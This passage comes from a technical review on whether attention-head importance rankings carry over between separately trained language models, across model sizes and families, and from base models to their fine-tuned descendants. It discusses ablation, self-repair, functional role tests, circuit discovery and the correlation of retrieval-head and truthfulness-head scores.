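To relate stability to importance, Bali and colleagues zeroed each head of the anchor model one at a time and measured the rise in perplexity on the 100 prompts. Within each layer, they then correlated the heads' stability with this rise. The correlations tended to fall from early to late layers, and they interpret this to mean that unstable heads matter more in later layers.

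They describe the correlations as "small and somewhat noisy" and plot them without listing the values. The plain-language summary of Bali and colleagues' conference version limits the claim to "some deeper layers".

Each layer has so few heads that the correlation within it is noisy. If stability and damage were unrelated, the correlation across 8 heads would have a standard deviation of about 0.38 (1/√7), and it would need an absolute value above 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. With the 12 heads per layer in GPT-2 small, the threshold is 0.58. A small correlation in one layer is therefore almost uninformative, so the evidence has to come from the trend across layers and configurations. Ablating the heads of the other 49 seeds too would have given 50 estimates per layer instead of one.

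A correlation within layers also leaves open what happens across the whole model, which is what a ranking of all the heads depends on. Consider these invented figures for two layers with three heads each:

| Head | Stability | Rise in perplexity when ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, head 1 | 0.99 | 6 |
| Layer 1, head 2 | 0.98 | 7 |
| Layer 1, head 3 | 0.97 | 8 |
| Layer 5, head 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Layer 5, head 2 | 0.70 | 2 |
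| Layer 5, head 3 | 0.65 | 3 |

Within each layer, the correlation between a head's stability and its importance is −1, so removing a less stable head does more damage. Across all six heads, the correlation is +0.88 because the heads in layer 1 are both more stable and more important than the others. The model's three most important heads all have excellent matches in other seeds. The published results don't show whether real models resemble this example.

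More importantly, Bali and colleagues ablated heads only in the anchor. They didn't check whether an important head's match was also important in the other model, so their result doesn't test the importance claim or the order claim. No published study appears to have correlated the importance scores of matched heads between separately pretrained language models. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* comes closest. It found weak agreement across five runs on which heads survive pruning, but those runs shared their pretrained weights, so their heads needed no matching.

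The models for a direct test already exist, because Bali and colleagues have released the weights of all their retrainings. Each of the smaller configurations has 1,225 pairs of models. Someone could ablate every head in both models of a pair, match the heads one to one, and correlate the damage from ablating matched heads, both within layers and across the whole model.

### Self-repair

Two heads with identical jobs in different models can get different ablation scores if the rest of one model compensates more for the loss. When researchers ablate a component, later components often change their output and make up for part of the damage, an effect called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in whole layers, where removing one attention layer led another to compensate. The effect appeared even in models trained without dropout, a training method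 that switches off random parts of the network and so rewards having backups.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads. They started from a head's direct effect (DE), which is how much the head's own output adds to the model's score, or logit, for the correct next token. If nothing later in the model reacted, ablating the head would change the logit by exactly the change in its direct effect. Self-repair is the difference:

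self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. An ablation ranking would then reflect less than half of the head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many later-layer heads in several model families. The repair was rarely complete, and for a single head it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it overcompensated, and the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of self-repair came from normalisation alone. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a helpful head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. Zero ablation can exaggerate this effect. Zeroing one last-layer head of Pythia-160M could raise the correct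 logit even when the head had been helping. Bali and colleagues also used zero ablation, so normalisation may have distorted some of their importance scores.

The best-documented case is the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small. Three "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output, and eight backup heads can take over from them. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the model normally favours the correct name over the wrong one by 2.57 logits. Removing all three name movers changed this margin by only 0.28. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

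An ordinary ranking barely detects the backups. Gong and colleagues scored rankings by the chance that a randomly chosen backup would rank above a randomly chosen head that isn't one, which is 0.5 for a random order. Ranking heads by single ablation gave 0.60. They then ranked each head by how much its ablation effect grew once the name movers were gone:

growth = effect of ablating the head without the name movers − effect of ablating it with them

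This raised the figure to 0.94. Removing other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at similar depths, gave only 0.40. The backups' importance therefore depends on which heads are missing.

Gong and colleagues prove that a score computed from the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely idle backup head from a useless one, whichever score is used. Models trained from two seeds could contain the same eleven heads, but the heads could still rank differently if the backups contribute more to normal operation in one model than in the other.

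### Why self-repair could differ between seeds

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components don't switch on after an ablation at all. Some later components push against an earlier component's signal all the time, and when the signal disappears, so does their opposition. They tested this by adjusting the signal gradually instead of deleting it, and found that a later component r contributes

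E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

to the model's answer. Here λ is 1 when the signal is intact, 0 when it is absent and −1 when it is reversed, and own_r is what r contributes without the signal. A negative γ_r makes r a counterweight. In four models judging whether statements were true, 68 of 81 later components had a γ_r reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. In the name-mover circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach fitted the equation, and all seven were counterweights.

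If this account is right, it gives a simple reason for rankings to disagree. Setting λ to 0 removes γ_r from each later component's contribution. Ignoring interactions between those components, the damage from deleting a signal with direct effect d is about

damage ≈ d + Σ γ_r

Suppose matched heads in two seeds both have a direct effect of 0.5, but their γ values sum to −0.1 in one seed and −0.4 in the other. The ablation scores are then 0.4 and 0.1, although the heads do the same thing. Ahmad and colleagues found that the size of γ_r was related to how closely the earlier component's output lined up with the later component's input weights. Retraining changes those weights, so it could also change the γ values. Nobody seems to have compared them across seeds.

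The account probably doesn't cover all self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39% of the repair in the name-mover circuit to two heads that lower the correct name's score, which fits the idea of a counterweight. But it found that the backup heads work by a different mechanism. Estimates of how much normalisation contributes also conflict. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to it, while Rushing and Nanda suggest 30%, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

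Some evidence suggests that self-repair changes with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on the name task and found that self-repair of one head in the circuit increased as fine-tuning went on. A head's direct effect and its ablation score can therefore diverge even when the head keeps its index and role. Reporting both for each matched pair would help show whether the heads themselves differ or only the network around them.

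### Four small models

The clearest example of heads dividing the same functions differently comes from four training runs of a tiny language model with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight heads and no MLP blocks. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) identified the heads that attend to the previous token, the heads that attend to the current token, and the induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. In the table, 0:4 means head 4 of layer 0, counting from zero.

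| Run | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

All four runs have the same three kinds of head, but runs 2 and 3 have only one induction head, while the other two runs have two. Ablating a single induction head would presumably do more damage in runs 2 and 3, where there is no second one to compensate. The head would then rank higher in those runs, even though it has the same role in all four.

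Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared the same four runs using susceptibilities, a measure that Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, had introduced. The method makes many small random changes to the trained weights and computes, for each head C and each token y in a context x,

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L)

where φ_C is the change in overall loss from altering head C alone, ℓ_xy is the loss on that token and L is the overall loss. A negative value suggests that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive one that it works against it.

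Each token gets 16 susceptibilities, one per head. Wang and colleagues computed them for 260,000 tokens and used UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar points close together, to draw each run's tokens as a map. All four maps show a long, thin shape with the same kinds of token in the same regions. Word endings lie along one side, for instance, and repeated sequences along the other. The main difference was that a group of spacing tokens separated from the main body during training in runs 1 and 2 but not in runs 3 and 4.

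The similarity between the maps is evidence that the four models treat text in similar ways overall, but it can't show whether a head ranking transfers. UMAP places tokens by the distances between their lists of 16 numbers, and shuffling the heads doesn't change those distances, so two runs could give identical maps with every role in a different head. About 95% of the variation in run 1 also lies along a single direction, in which all the heads rise and fall together. Susceptibility isn't a substitute for an ablation score either, since Baker and colleagues found that it hardly correlated with the change in loss after ablation.

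A head's role may predict its importance more consistently when other heads can't compensate. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained a small model from five seeds and tested each of its eight second-layer heads with the other seven ablated. Across the 40 heads, those with stronger induction behaviour had higher accuracy and lower loss. This test measures what a head can do alone, whereas ordinary ablation measures how much performance drops when the head is removed. Scores from heads tested alone might transfer better between seeds because they avoid much of the variation caused by backup heads, but they would also give high ranks to heads that contribute little to the intact model.

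### Why heads and neurons might differ

Layer depth could explain much of the apparent conflict between the head and neuron results. In GPT-2 small, much of the damage from removing recurring neurons seemed to come from the first layer. Heads in early layers are also among the most stable across seeds. If they are among the most important too, stability and importance would be positively correlated across the whole model for heads, as for neurons, and the negative correlation would appear only within later layers.

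Studies of neurons and attention heads also measure similarity differently. The correlation that Gurnee and colleagues used for neurons subtracts each neuron's average activation, so constant activation doesn't raise the score. The cosine similarity between attention patterns has no such correction, so a head that attends almost entirely to the first token, whatever the text, would closely match any similar head in another model, even if it contributed very little. A few such heads in the later layers would be both stable and unimportant, which could produce the trend that Bali and colleagues found even if important computations did not tend to vary between seeds.

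The studies also used different comparison groups. The neuron studies compared the damage from removing groups of recurring neurons with the damage from removing those that recurred least, which may be unusually dispensable. Bali and colleagues compared individual heads with others in the same layer. Even the least stable layer of their 8-layer example had an average similarity of 0.70, so an "unstable" head in their study can still have a fairly close match in other models. Most neurons in GPT-2 have no convincing match.

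## The same roles in different places: heads compared by function

Two training runs can produce the same kinds of attention head in different numbers, as the four tiny models in the previous section did. A one-to-one matching then leaves some heads without a partner. Comparing heads by role avoids this problem. Researchers define a role by a test, run the test on every head, and check whether each model has heads that pass. This also works for models of different sizes or from different families.

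### Tests for four roles

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, describe tests for several roles, including these four:

| Role | What the head does | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it | Attention to that following token when a random sequence repeats |
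| Successor | Raises the probability of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday" | Share of items for which the head's weights favour the right successor over all the others in the test |
| Name mover | Attends to a name earlier in the text and copies it to the output | Share of names that come out among the head's top five tokens if it attends to them fully |
| Copy suppression | Attends to an earlier word that the model is about to predict and lowers its probability | Share of the head's effect that remains after ablating everything else it does |

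For the induction test, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, give the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. A head's score is

S = average over i of A(token i in the second copy → token i + 1 in the first copy)

where A is the attention weight. A perfect induction head would score 1, and a head that spread its attention evenly over the text would score about 0.014.

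The copy-suppression score compares two ablations, one that spares only the head's copy suppression and one that removes the whole head:

score = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(whole head ablated)

Here D measures how far the model's predictions move from normal. A score of 1 means copy suppression accounts for everything the head contributes.

None of these tests measures how important a head is. The copy-suppression score is a share of the head's own effect, so a head with almost no effect can score highly. The induction test measures only where a head attends, while the successor and name-mover tests measure only what a head would write if it attended to the right token.

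The cut-off for counting a head as having a role also affects the result. Tigges and colleagues generally required a score above 10%, whereas Yin and Steinhardt took the highest-scoring 2% of heads in each model. Every model has a top 2%, even if none of its heads has the role, so Yin and Steinhardt's cut-off can't show that a role is missing.

### Five axes of correspondence

Heads that pass the same test in two models may also be alike in other ways. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five axes along which a finding about one model might hold for another.

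- *Functional.* Both models have components that meet the same functional definition, wherever these are.
- *Developmental.* The components appear at a similar point in training, for example after 2 billion tokens.
- *Positional.* They are in similar places, either in absolute terms (layer 3) or in relative terms (halfway through the network).
- *Relational.* They interact with other components in the same way, for example by reading the output of a previous-token head.
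- *Configurational.* They correspond to similar regions or shapes in the space of weights or activations.

Trott thinks function is probably the only one of the five axes on which two components must match to count as doing the same thing. Matches on the other axes make the identification more convincing. Induction heads are largely consistent across models on four of the five. They occur in models of many sizes, form at similar times, work with previous-token heads and tend to sit at similar relative depths.

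The axes also differ in how much they help someone examining a new model. Functional correspondence gives a reason to expect a head with the same role to exist, but positional correspondence would reduce the number of layers to search. Developmental correspondence helps little if the model's developer released no training checkpoints.

### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on previous-token heads, using nine PolyPythias seeds at each of four sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The models read sentences from ten English stories. For a sentence of n tokens, the score of head h was its average attention to the preceding token:

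R_h = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

Trott recorded the highest score in each model at each of 16 checkpoints. In all four sizes, this score rose sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The curves of same-size models trained from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, the rise began slightly earlier, was steeper and reached a higher peak.

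These correlations are high partly because every curve starts low and ends high, but they also depend on when the curves rise. If the curves were simple steps, high only at the last five of the 16 checkpoints, delaying one curve's rise by one checkpoint would lower the correlation to about 0.86. However, each curve follows the model's highest score, whichever head has it, so two models could have nearly identical curves even if the role moved between heads in one of them.

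The location of these heads varied much more. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest ones formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, the results showed some sign of a peak in the middle layers but little consistency overall. The positional results also changed when Trott scored heads by the ratio of previous-token attention to self-attention, but the developmental results did not.

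Trott measured attention and didn't ablate any heads, so the experiment shows when and where previous-token heads form but not how much each model depends on them. The results partly support the claim that heads have counterparts in other models, but they don't test the claim about the importance of those heads.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) studies a harder role, working out which meaning of an ambiguous word applies. In "marinated lamb", for instance, a head with this role would attend from "lamb" to "marinated". In all nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter model, this attention rose most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the others.

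This is the same split that Trott found for previous-token heads, and the two tests may be identifying some of the same heads. The disambiguating word always came immediately before the ambiguous one, so a plain previous-token head would pass. When Rivière and Trott moved the disambiguating word further away, as in "tense kind of atmosphere", the heads they had identified in the main 14-million-parameter model were not very robust, while several heads in the 410-million-parameter model were much more so. Two heads can therefore look equivalent in a role test on one kind of sentence but behave differently on other text.

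Heads that passed the test also weren't always important. Ablating them clearly impaired the smaller model's ability to separate meanings, but in the larger model, by the end of training, ablating them did no more damage than ablating comparison heads.

### Finding circuits with EAP-IG

The 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues predates Trott's but went further by testing whether models use the heads that pass. It covered Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on four tasks: indirect object identification, choosing a pronoun that fits a name, completing a range of years with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, so the study needed a fast way to find circuits.

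It used EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), the method whose stability Méloux and colleagues later tested. Each normal prompt has a corrupted version that calls for a different answer. The score of the edge from component u to component v estimates how much the loss would change if v received u's output from the corrupted prompt instead:

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · average over k of g_v(k)

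Here z_u and z′_u are u's outputs on the normal and corrupted prompts, and g_v(k) is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input at the k-th of several points between the two prompts. Averaging over these points reduces the error that curvature causes in ordinary attribution patching.

Tigges and colleagues then kept the edges with the highest absolute scores. They searched sets of up to 5% of the model's edges for the smallest one that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when all the other edges carried values from the corrupted prompt.

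### The name circuit from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters

For the indirect-object task, they also worked out by hand what the heads in Pythia-160M do. The task is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary".

1. Induction heads respond to the second "John" as a repeat.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use this information to steer the name movers away from "John".
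3. Name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Copy-suppression heads attend to the names already mentioned and mainly lower the probability of "John", which occurred twice.

The larger Pythia models have much the same circuit, except that duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token, also take part in the first step. GPT-2 small has these kinds of heads too, but its copy-suppression heads lower the probability of the correct name, whereas Pythia's help the model answer correctly. Ablating these heads would therefore tend to improve GPT-2's performance on the task and reduce Pythia's, so a ranking by signed effect would put the same role near opposite ends of the list in the two families.

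In Pythia-160M, heads gained and lost roles during training. Head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, head 9 in layer 5, lost that role near the end of training, just as head 0 in layer 11 became a stronger successor. Performance on the tasks stayed roughly level, so a list of important heads could go out of date without a visible change in what the model could do.

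To find out whether the algorithm changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues used path patching, which isolates the effect of one component on another. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much an S-inhibition head affects the name movers. The researcher runs the model on the normal prompt but gives that head its output from an altered prompt, holds all the other heads at their normal outputs, and records what the name movers would then produce. In a final run on the normal prompt, the researcher inserts only those name-mover outputs and measures the change in the answer. For each step of the circuit, the score was

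share explained = total effect of the heads that pass the role tests / total effect of all heads that could act at that step

with effects taken as absolute values. Name movers and copy-suppression heads accounted for more than 70% of the direct effect on the answer. Scores for the other steps were generally above 50%, and all three remained fairly steady at every checkpoint tested after the circuit had formed. The same was true of the larger models.

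The researchers identified the heads again at each checkpoint, so the score could stay steady even if every head had been replaced. The steady score is good evidence that the roles persist, though the tests for those roles were sometimes loose. For the first step, a head qualified if its induction or duplicate-token score was above average. A share of 50% also means that heads without a known role produce half of the effect at that step.

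### Overlap and size

The circuits' components changed more than these scores did. Tigges and colleagues used Jaccard similarity to compare each checkpoint's set of heads and MLP blocks with those of all earlier checkpoints, then smoothed the resulting curve. The curves for larger models were higher and had fewer sudden drops, while those for the 70- and 160-million-parameter models fluctuated. The pronoun circuits could change substantially even late in training. Similarity to the final circuit generally rose during training.

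Some of the fluctuation may come from measurement. The researchers extracted each circuit once, using only 70 prompts for the name task, and Méloux and colleagues' bootstrap results suggest that another sample of prompts could have given noticeably different circuits. The curves also lack a baseline for the similarity expected by chance, which depends on circuit size. If two unrelated circuits each contain a share p of a model's components, their similarity is about p/(2 − p), or 0.05 when p is 10% and 0.33 when p is 50%.

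Low overlap doesn't imply a different mechanism either. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, varying how common the copied tokens were in the training data. The circuits differed in structure, even when the extraction was repeated with tokens of similar frequency. But edges found only with one group of tokens also improved performance on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges common to most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the same procedure detected a difference in function.

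Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of components in the circuit was 0.9 for the years task, 0.72 for both the name task and verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. With only six Pythia sizes in this range, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and only the years task meets that threshold. Tigges and colleagues attribute the trend to more heads performing the same role in larger models. If so, individual heads with that role would tend to rank lower as model size increases.

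The study has one training run per size, so it can't separate the effects of size and seed. All the models also share an architecture, a training recipe and a dataset. Tigges and colleagues warn that more complex tasks allow more varied algorithms and might show less agreement.

### Harder tasks and other families

Some roles are known to occur outside Pythia. Gould and colleagues found successor heads in several large language models, according to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026). There is less evidence about more abstract roles.

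Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a task with arbitrary tokens. Each example follows the pattern ABA or ABB, and the model has to complete a new one in the same way. After two examples, it was correct 95% of the time. They wrote pairs of prompts in which the same token stood for A in one and B in the other, copied a head's output from one prompt to the other, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. They identified three roles: symbol abstraction heads in early layers turn tokens into variables, symbolic induction heads in intermediate layers predict the next variable, and retrieval heads in later layers turn that variable back into a token.

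*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) later reported one of these roles, the symbol abstraction head, in transformers trained from scratch on this kind of task. In those models, a rotation mechanism then applied the rule to the new example, whereas Yang and colleagues attribute the later steps in Llama to the other two kinds of head. The first step may therefore be more widely shared than the rest of the algorithm, though training on the task itself also makes a suitable head more likely to form.

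Differences between families can be much larger than those between Pythia sizes. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) ablated heads in three Pythia and three Qwen2.5 models on the name task and counted how many it took to cause 80% of the possible damage.

| Model | Layers | Layer of the top head | Heads ablated for 80% damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 12 | 2 |
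| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 16 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 23 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0 | 1 |

In Pythia, the top head was between half and two thirds of the way through the network. In the two larger Qwen models, it was in the first layer. It can't be a name mover of the kind in Pythia's circuit there, because no earlier head has detected the repeated name. Ablating heads in the first layer of those two models also destroyed their recall of facts, so these heads may do something necessary for nearly every task.

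*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes heads like this in several Llama models and two Qwen models, usually in the first or second layer. Ablating them hurt performance on many kinds of tasks and often made the model repeat itself. One such head in Llama 3.1 8B attended almost entirely to the beginning-of-text marker.

Venkatesh attributes the concentration in Qwen to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. Ablating one shared set disrupts six or seven heads at once in these models, so "one head" in Qwen is a larger unit than one head in Pythia. Venkatesh notes that the families also differ in training data and recipe. In addition, the scores used to order the heads came from only 20 sentences per model. The table is still a reason to be cautious about role rankings, because the most important head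 for a task may not have any of the roles that researchers associate with it.

### One algorithm with different parts

In toy models, researchers can sometimes work out the whole algorithm and see which parts of it vary between seeds. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to take two elements of a mathematical group, a and b, and output their combination ab. Adding hours on a clock is one example, and combining two successive shuffles of five cards is a harder one.

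Chughtai and colleagues found that every network they analysed used the same general method. A representation ρ assigns each group element a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices has the same result as combining the two elements. The network

1. turns a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b);
2. multiplies them to get ρ(ab);
3. scores each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal, which is largest when c = ab.

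On a clock with n hours, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n), where the whole number k identifies the representation. The score peaks when c equals a + b.

A group usually has several representations that a network can use, and Chughtai and colleagues found that the choice varied between seeds. They trained 50 networks on the group of 120 shuffles of five objects. Networks most commonly learned two representations, but some learned more, and the combinations differed. The networks consistently learned one representation early, which records only whether a shuffle is odd or even, but they learned the others in varying order. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that networks follow common principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. Strong universality would require the same features and circuits in every network.

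In the network they examined most closely, 119 of the 128 neurons worked with one four-dimensional representation, seven worked with the odd-or-even one, and two were always off. Removing the product ρ(ab) for the four-dimensional representation raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, while removing it for the odd-or-even representation raised the loss only to 0.0009. A network that had learned a different main representation would have no counterparts for the neurons at the top of this network's neuron ranking, even though it followed the same three steps.

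Other researchers disagree about what the common algorithm is. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, reverse-engineered networks trained on the same shuffling task and concluded that the networks rely on the group's subgroups instead. For modular addition (the clock example), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that solutions earlier work had treated as different algorithms are versions of a single abstract one. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) also reconciles modular-addition circuits that Zhong and colleagues had reported as completely different.

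How universal a role appears therefore depends on how broadly researchers define it. The role "combines two group elements" would describe every network that solves the task, but it would apply to nearly all the neurons, so it wouldn't help researchers choose which to inspect. The narrower role "computes with this particular representation" applies only to specific neurons, but it isn't found in every seed.

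### Ranking roles instead of heads

Researchers can rank roles by ablating together all the heads that pass the test for each role. A role's score then depends less on whether one head or three perform it, and heads with the same role can't mask one another's importance. Yin and Steinhardt did this for two roles in 12 models (seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2) to find out which heads allow a model to learn a new task from examples in its prompt.

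They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output carries a compact description of the task. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task, inserted this average into prompts whose example answers had been shuffled, and measured how much it raised the score of the correct answer. A head can score high for both roles, so when they ablated one group, they left out any head in the top 2% for the other role.

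Function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for accuracy on these tasks in all three families, except in the 70-million-parameter model, where the two were about equally important. The gap widened with model size. Above 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads.

A ranking of roles, like a ranking of heads, is specific to a task, and the order here depended on what the researchers measured. When they also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models got larger.

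Heads also changed roles during training. Many function-vector heads in Pythia had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. Ranking heads by name would not have revealed this shared pattern, because the heads involved are in different positions in each model.

A ranking of roles for a particular task is therefore more likely to transfer than a ranking of named heads. Researchers can use it to decide which tests to run first on a new model, and those tests then identify the heads. But Yin and Steinhardt ranked only two roles, and the path-patching scores of Tigges and colleagues don't compare one step of the circuit with another, so the evidence that longer rankings transfer is weak. A role ranking also leaves out any component whose role nobody has described, including some that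 the model may depend on most.

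## Head rankings between a base model, its fine-tuned descendants and unrelated models

A fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of its base model, so researchers can compare the two models' head rankings by index number. Head rankings carry over well among a base model and the models fine-tuned from it. Between separately trained models, the published correlations are close to zero, but researchers also computed these by index number, so they are weak evidence about whether the models have similar heads.

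### Retrieval heads

The earlier result concerns retrieval heads, which copy information from a long text into the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence (the "needle") in unrelated text, asked the model about it, and tracked every head while the model wrote its answer. They counted a token as copied by a head if the token was in the needle and the head's strongest attention fell on it there. The retrieval score of head h is

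score(h) = |g_h ∩ k| / |k|

where k is the set of tokens in the needle and g_h is the set of tokens the head copied. A head that copies 9 of 10 needle tokens scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model. Only about 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1, and roughly half to three quarters scored zero.

Head scores in base models and their variants, including a long-context version of Llama 2 7B and a chat version of Qwen1.5 14B, had a Pearson correlation above 0.8. Scores from different model families correlated at less than 0.1. Because so many heads score zero, a Pearson correlation depends mainly on the few heads with high scores. The result is therefore better evidence that a base model and its variants share the same important heads than that they rank those heads in the same order.

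*A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) later compared full rankings of heads. It scored each head by how much more it attends to the relevant passage when the question is about that passage than when the question is uninformative. On text tasks, the head rankings of the SALMONN models, which also handle audio and video, had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.97 with those of the vision-language models they were built from.

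Other researchers counted how many retrieval heads were still retrieval heads after further training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, compared the top 5% of heads in two pairs of models. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, trained nine small models, then continued training them on long texts. They counted every head that scored at least 0.1 as a retrieval head.

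| Model | Further training | Retrieval heads kept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Image and text training, giving Qwen3-VL-8B | 46 of 58 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Instruction tuning | 34 of 39 |
| Nine models with 0.6 billion parameters | 8 billion tokens of long texts | 51 of 52 |

Two lists of 58 heads chosen at random from a model of Qwen3-8B's size would share about three heads. Changing the test could alter the list of top heads more than fine-tuning did. When Li and colleagues lengthened the input from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens without changing the model, only 60–76% of the top heads stayed the same, depending on the task.

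### Truthfulness scores

Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, studied a different property, whether a head's output shows that an answer fits the context. They gave a model some context, a question and either a correct or a hallucinated answer, and recorded each head's output x at the last token of the answer. For each head they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability that the answer is correct:

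p(x) = σ(θ · x)

Here θ is a vector of learned weights, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The head's Truth Score is the probe's accuracy on held-out examples, averaged over five splits of the data.

They compared base models with descendants that also accept images, including LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, which come from Vicuna-7B.

| Comparison | Pearson correlation of Truth Scores |
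|---|---|
| Base models and descendants, comparable probing data | 0.77 to 0.98 |
| Vicuna-7B and its LLaVA descendants, different probing data | 0.51 to 0.64 |
| Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, an unrelated model | 0.04 to 0.08 |

The Mistral figures come from tests with different probing data, so the fair comparison is with 0.51–0.64. The change of data alone could explain the drop from the first row to the second. Probing Vicuna on both datasets and correlating the two sets of scores would show how much agreement to expect when only the data changes.

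### Inheritance through shared weights

A fine-tuned model starts as a copy of its base model, so their head rankings are initially identical apart from measurement error. A high correlation after fine-tuning means that fine-tuning left most of the ranking in place. This correlation isn't evidence of universality, which requires separately trained networks to learn the same heads.

Choi and colleagues' weight measurements support this explanation. They measured the difference between two models' attention weights with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared differences. Averaged over layers and heads, the difference between Vicuna and its LLaVA descendants was about 0.03, which shows that the descendants kept most of Vicuna's attention weights. The difference between Vicuna and Mistral was about 1.01, but their heads could still do the same things, because a copy of Vicuna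 with its heads shuffled would also be far from the original by this measure.

Choi and colleagues also argue that truthful heads survive fine-tuning because they are in the layers it changes least. The weight changes were concentrated in early layers, while 16 of LLaVA-1.5's top 20 heads (80%) were in layers 10 to 31. But those are 22 of the model's 32 layers, so about 14 of 20 randomly chosen heads would be there on average.

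A head's score can also change when its weight matrices don't. Tokui and colleagues repeated their long-text training with all the attention matrices frozen. In one run, the number of retrieval heads still rose from 3 to 8, compared with 9 after full training. The rest of the network had changed the heads' inputs, and small scaling factors inside the heads could still adjust. A fine-tuned model whose attention weights are similar to its base model's will therefore probably, but not certainly, inherit the base model's head ranking.

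### Comparing unrelated models by index

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Choi and colleagues describe matching the heads of unrelated models before correlating their scores. Because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, two models could have the same heads and still show almost no correlation when heads are paired by index.

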